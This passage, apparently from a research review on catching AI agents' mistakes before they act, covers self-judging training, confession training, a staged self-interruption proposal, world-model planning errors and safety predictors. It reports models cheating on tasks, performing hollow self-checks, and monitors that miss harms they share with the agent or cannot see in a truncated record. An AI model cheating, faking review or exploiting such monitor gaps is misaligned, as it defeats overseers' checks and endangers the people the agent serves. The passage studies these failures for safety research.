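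Neither kind of training helped the smallest model much. Training on judging raised its score by 0 to 3.4 points on four sets of problems, when the score counted its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Learning to judge answers may also give a model practice at solving problems, since it often has to work through a problem to find out whether an answer is right. The higher scores therefore don't show that a warning gained influence over the model's answers.

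In a further test, closer to that of a brake, the researchers took unfinished solutions to 1,545 problems, had another model insert mistakes, and asked their models to continue. The model trained on judging reached the right answer more often than both the untrained model and the one trained on solving. It seems to have become better at noticing errors in time to correct them. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average score on ordinary problems, at 40.3% for the largest model. All the models were small, and the problems had answers that a program could check, whereas a program can rarely check whether a booking or an email is right.

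Training can also produce empty checks. Chen and colleagues cite analyses which found that models often write as if reviewing their work, although the review hardly affects the answer. They think their own models wrote less because the models dropped such checks. Rewarding visible reflection could easily produce more of them, so a better measure is how often a check changes a wrong action and leaves a right one alone. In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026) first teach a model to reflect on its reasoning and then train it to correct itself. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than earlier methods that train models to reason about safety.

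### From confession to prevention

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to report on its own behaviour after finishing a task. The reward for this confession depends only on whether it is honest, so admitting to a broken rule does not lower the reward. The confessions were often accurate even when the model had cheated on the task.

A confession meets only some of the requirements for a brake. It shows that the model can recognise what it did, but it comes after the act, and rewarding honest reports does not by itself teach the model to behave differently. The developer's software could hold back an agent's request until the report is ready. The model would then have to report just as accurately on an action that has not yet had any effect.

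An untested proposal from May 2026 would use confessions as the first of five training stages, each teaching the model to recognize its mistakes earlier. In the second stage, the model would learn to correct itself before ending its reply, and in the third, to interrupt itself partway through a mistake. It would then learn to hesitate just before making a mistake, and finally to avoid it without a visible pause. Models from earlier stages would mark where mistakes begin, providing training examples for later stages. Training would reward every accurate interruption, with larger rewards for earlier ones.

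The argument for this order is that recognising a mistake is easier than preventing it, because the warning signal does not yet have to outweigh whatever favours the action. Training on recognition would build this signal first, then connect it to the action step by step.

The proposal includes an experiment that could prove it wrong. A model would answer questions about invented people and places from a database, so that researchers could mark where each false claim begins. They would measure how many tokens the model writes before correcting itself, and train probes to detect a coming mistake from unfinished answers. If the model interrupts itself earlier but the probes can't detect the mistake any earlier, the model has probably learned superficial cues about when to interrupt. The method would also fail if the model began to hedge or interrupt itself on questions that the database answers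 fully.

Even if the training works, it can't make information available before the model has computed it. The evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, for example, depended on the completed answer. The training is more promising for preventing a dangerous booking, because the agent has read all the relevant facts well before the final click.

### Agents with an explicit forward model

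Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used separate predictors. A safety critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state later, so the agent can discard risky actions before acting. A world model predicts the next state, which lets a planner compare the results of many possible actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work from 2018 agents that used learned representations for control to later ones that planned or practised inside their own predictions. Many recent world models predict a compact vector representing the next image, rather than the image itself.

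Such an agent's planner chooses whichever action has the best predicted result, which gives it a connection between prediction and action that language models often seem to lack. But Wang and colleagues show that a predictor can be accurate on average and still lead the planner to choose the wrong action. Suppose a cart moves exactly as far as the agent commands, but the world model predicts only 90% of the distance. The model predicts 9 cm for a command of 10 cm, and 9.9 cm for a command of 11 cm. If the goal is to move the cart 10 cm, the planner will therefore choose the 11 cm command over the 10 cm one, and the cart will go 1 cm too far.

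To look for this fault, Wang and colleagues took recorded steps from four simulated tasks, such as moving through a doorway or pushing a block. For each step, they kept the starting state and the recorded outcome fixed and changed the action slightly to bring the model's prediction closer to that outcome. They often found an altered action whose predicted outcome matched the recorded one better than the real action's did. When they ran these altered actions in the simulator, the results differed on average from the recorded outcome.

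The cart shows that almost any imperfect predictor will have this fault to some degree, so its size matters more for planning than its existence. Larger changes to the action led to larger misses, and in several tests the model still often preferred the wrong action at the largest change tried.

Wang and colleagues then added a penalty to the training. During training, a search looks for nearby actions that match the recorded outcome better than the real action, and the penalty applies if the actions it finds do so on average. With this penalty, success rates rose by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the task and the model. The largest gain was from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of the doorway task. They tuned the penalty separately for each task but used published settings for the original models, which may account for part of the gain.

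They also improved planning by carrying out the wrongly preferred actions and training the model on the actual outcomes. Such mistakes are harmless in a simulator. An agent that works with real clients would have to make dangerous bookings to learn this way, so it would need a realistic simulation or records of past accidents instead.

### When the predictor misses what the agent misses

A predictor prevents fewer failures if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent would fail in 100 runs. If the predictor misses 10% of failures regardless of their cause, 10 still happen. But if 50 of the 100 occur because neither model has learned that hot water can be dangerous in pregnancy, the predictor misses all 50 and 10% of the others, so 55 still happen.

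The results of Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest when a model checks itself. SafePred's main tests paired a GPT-4o agent with a predictor from another company.

Two different models can still miss the same harm if they receive the same incomplete record. SafePred's predictor receives at most the seven most recent steps. The spa booking takes more steps than that, so the page that lists the client's pregnancy could drop out of the record before the final click, unless the agent's plan or the current screen still mentions the pregnancy.

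Tests can also miss blind spots that the models share. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B helped to produce Thought-Aligner's training examples and were also among the agents it protected. Human reviewers checked the corrections, but on ToolEmu another language model both simulated the tools and judged whether each run was safe. If none of these models detected a danger, the run would count as safe.
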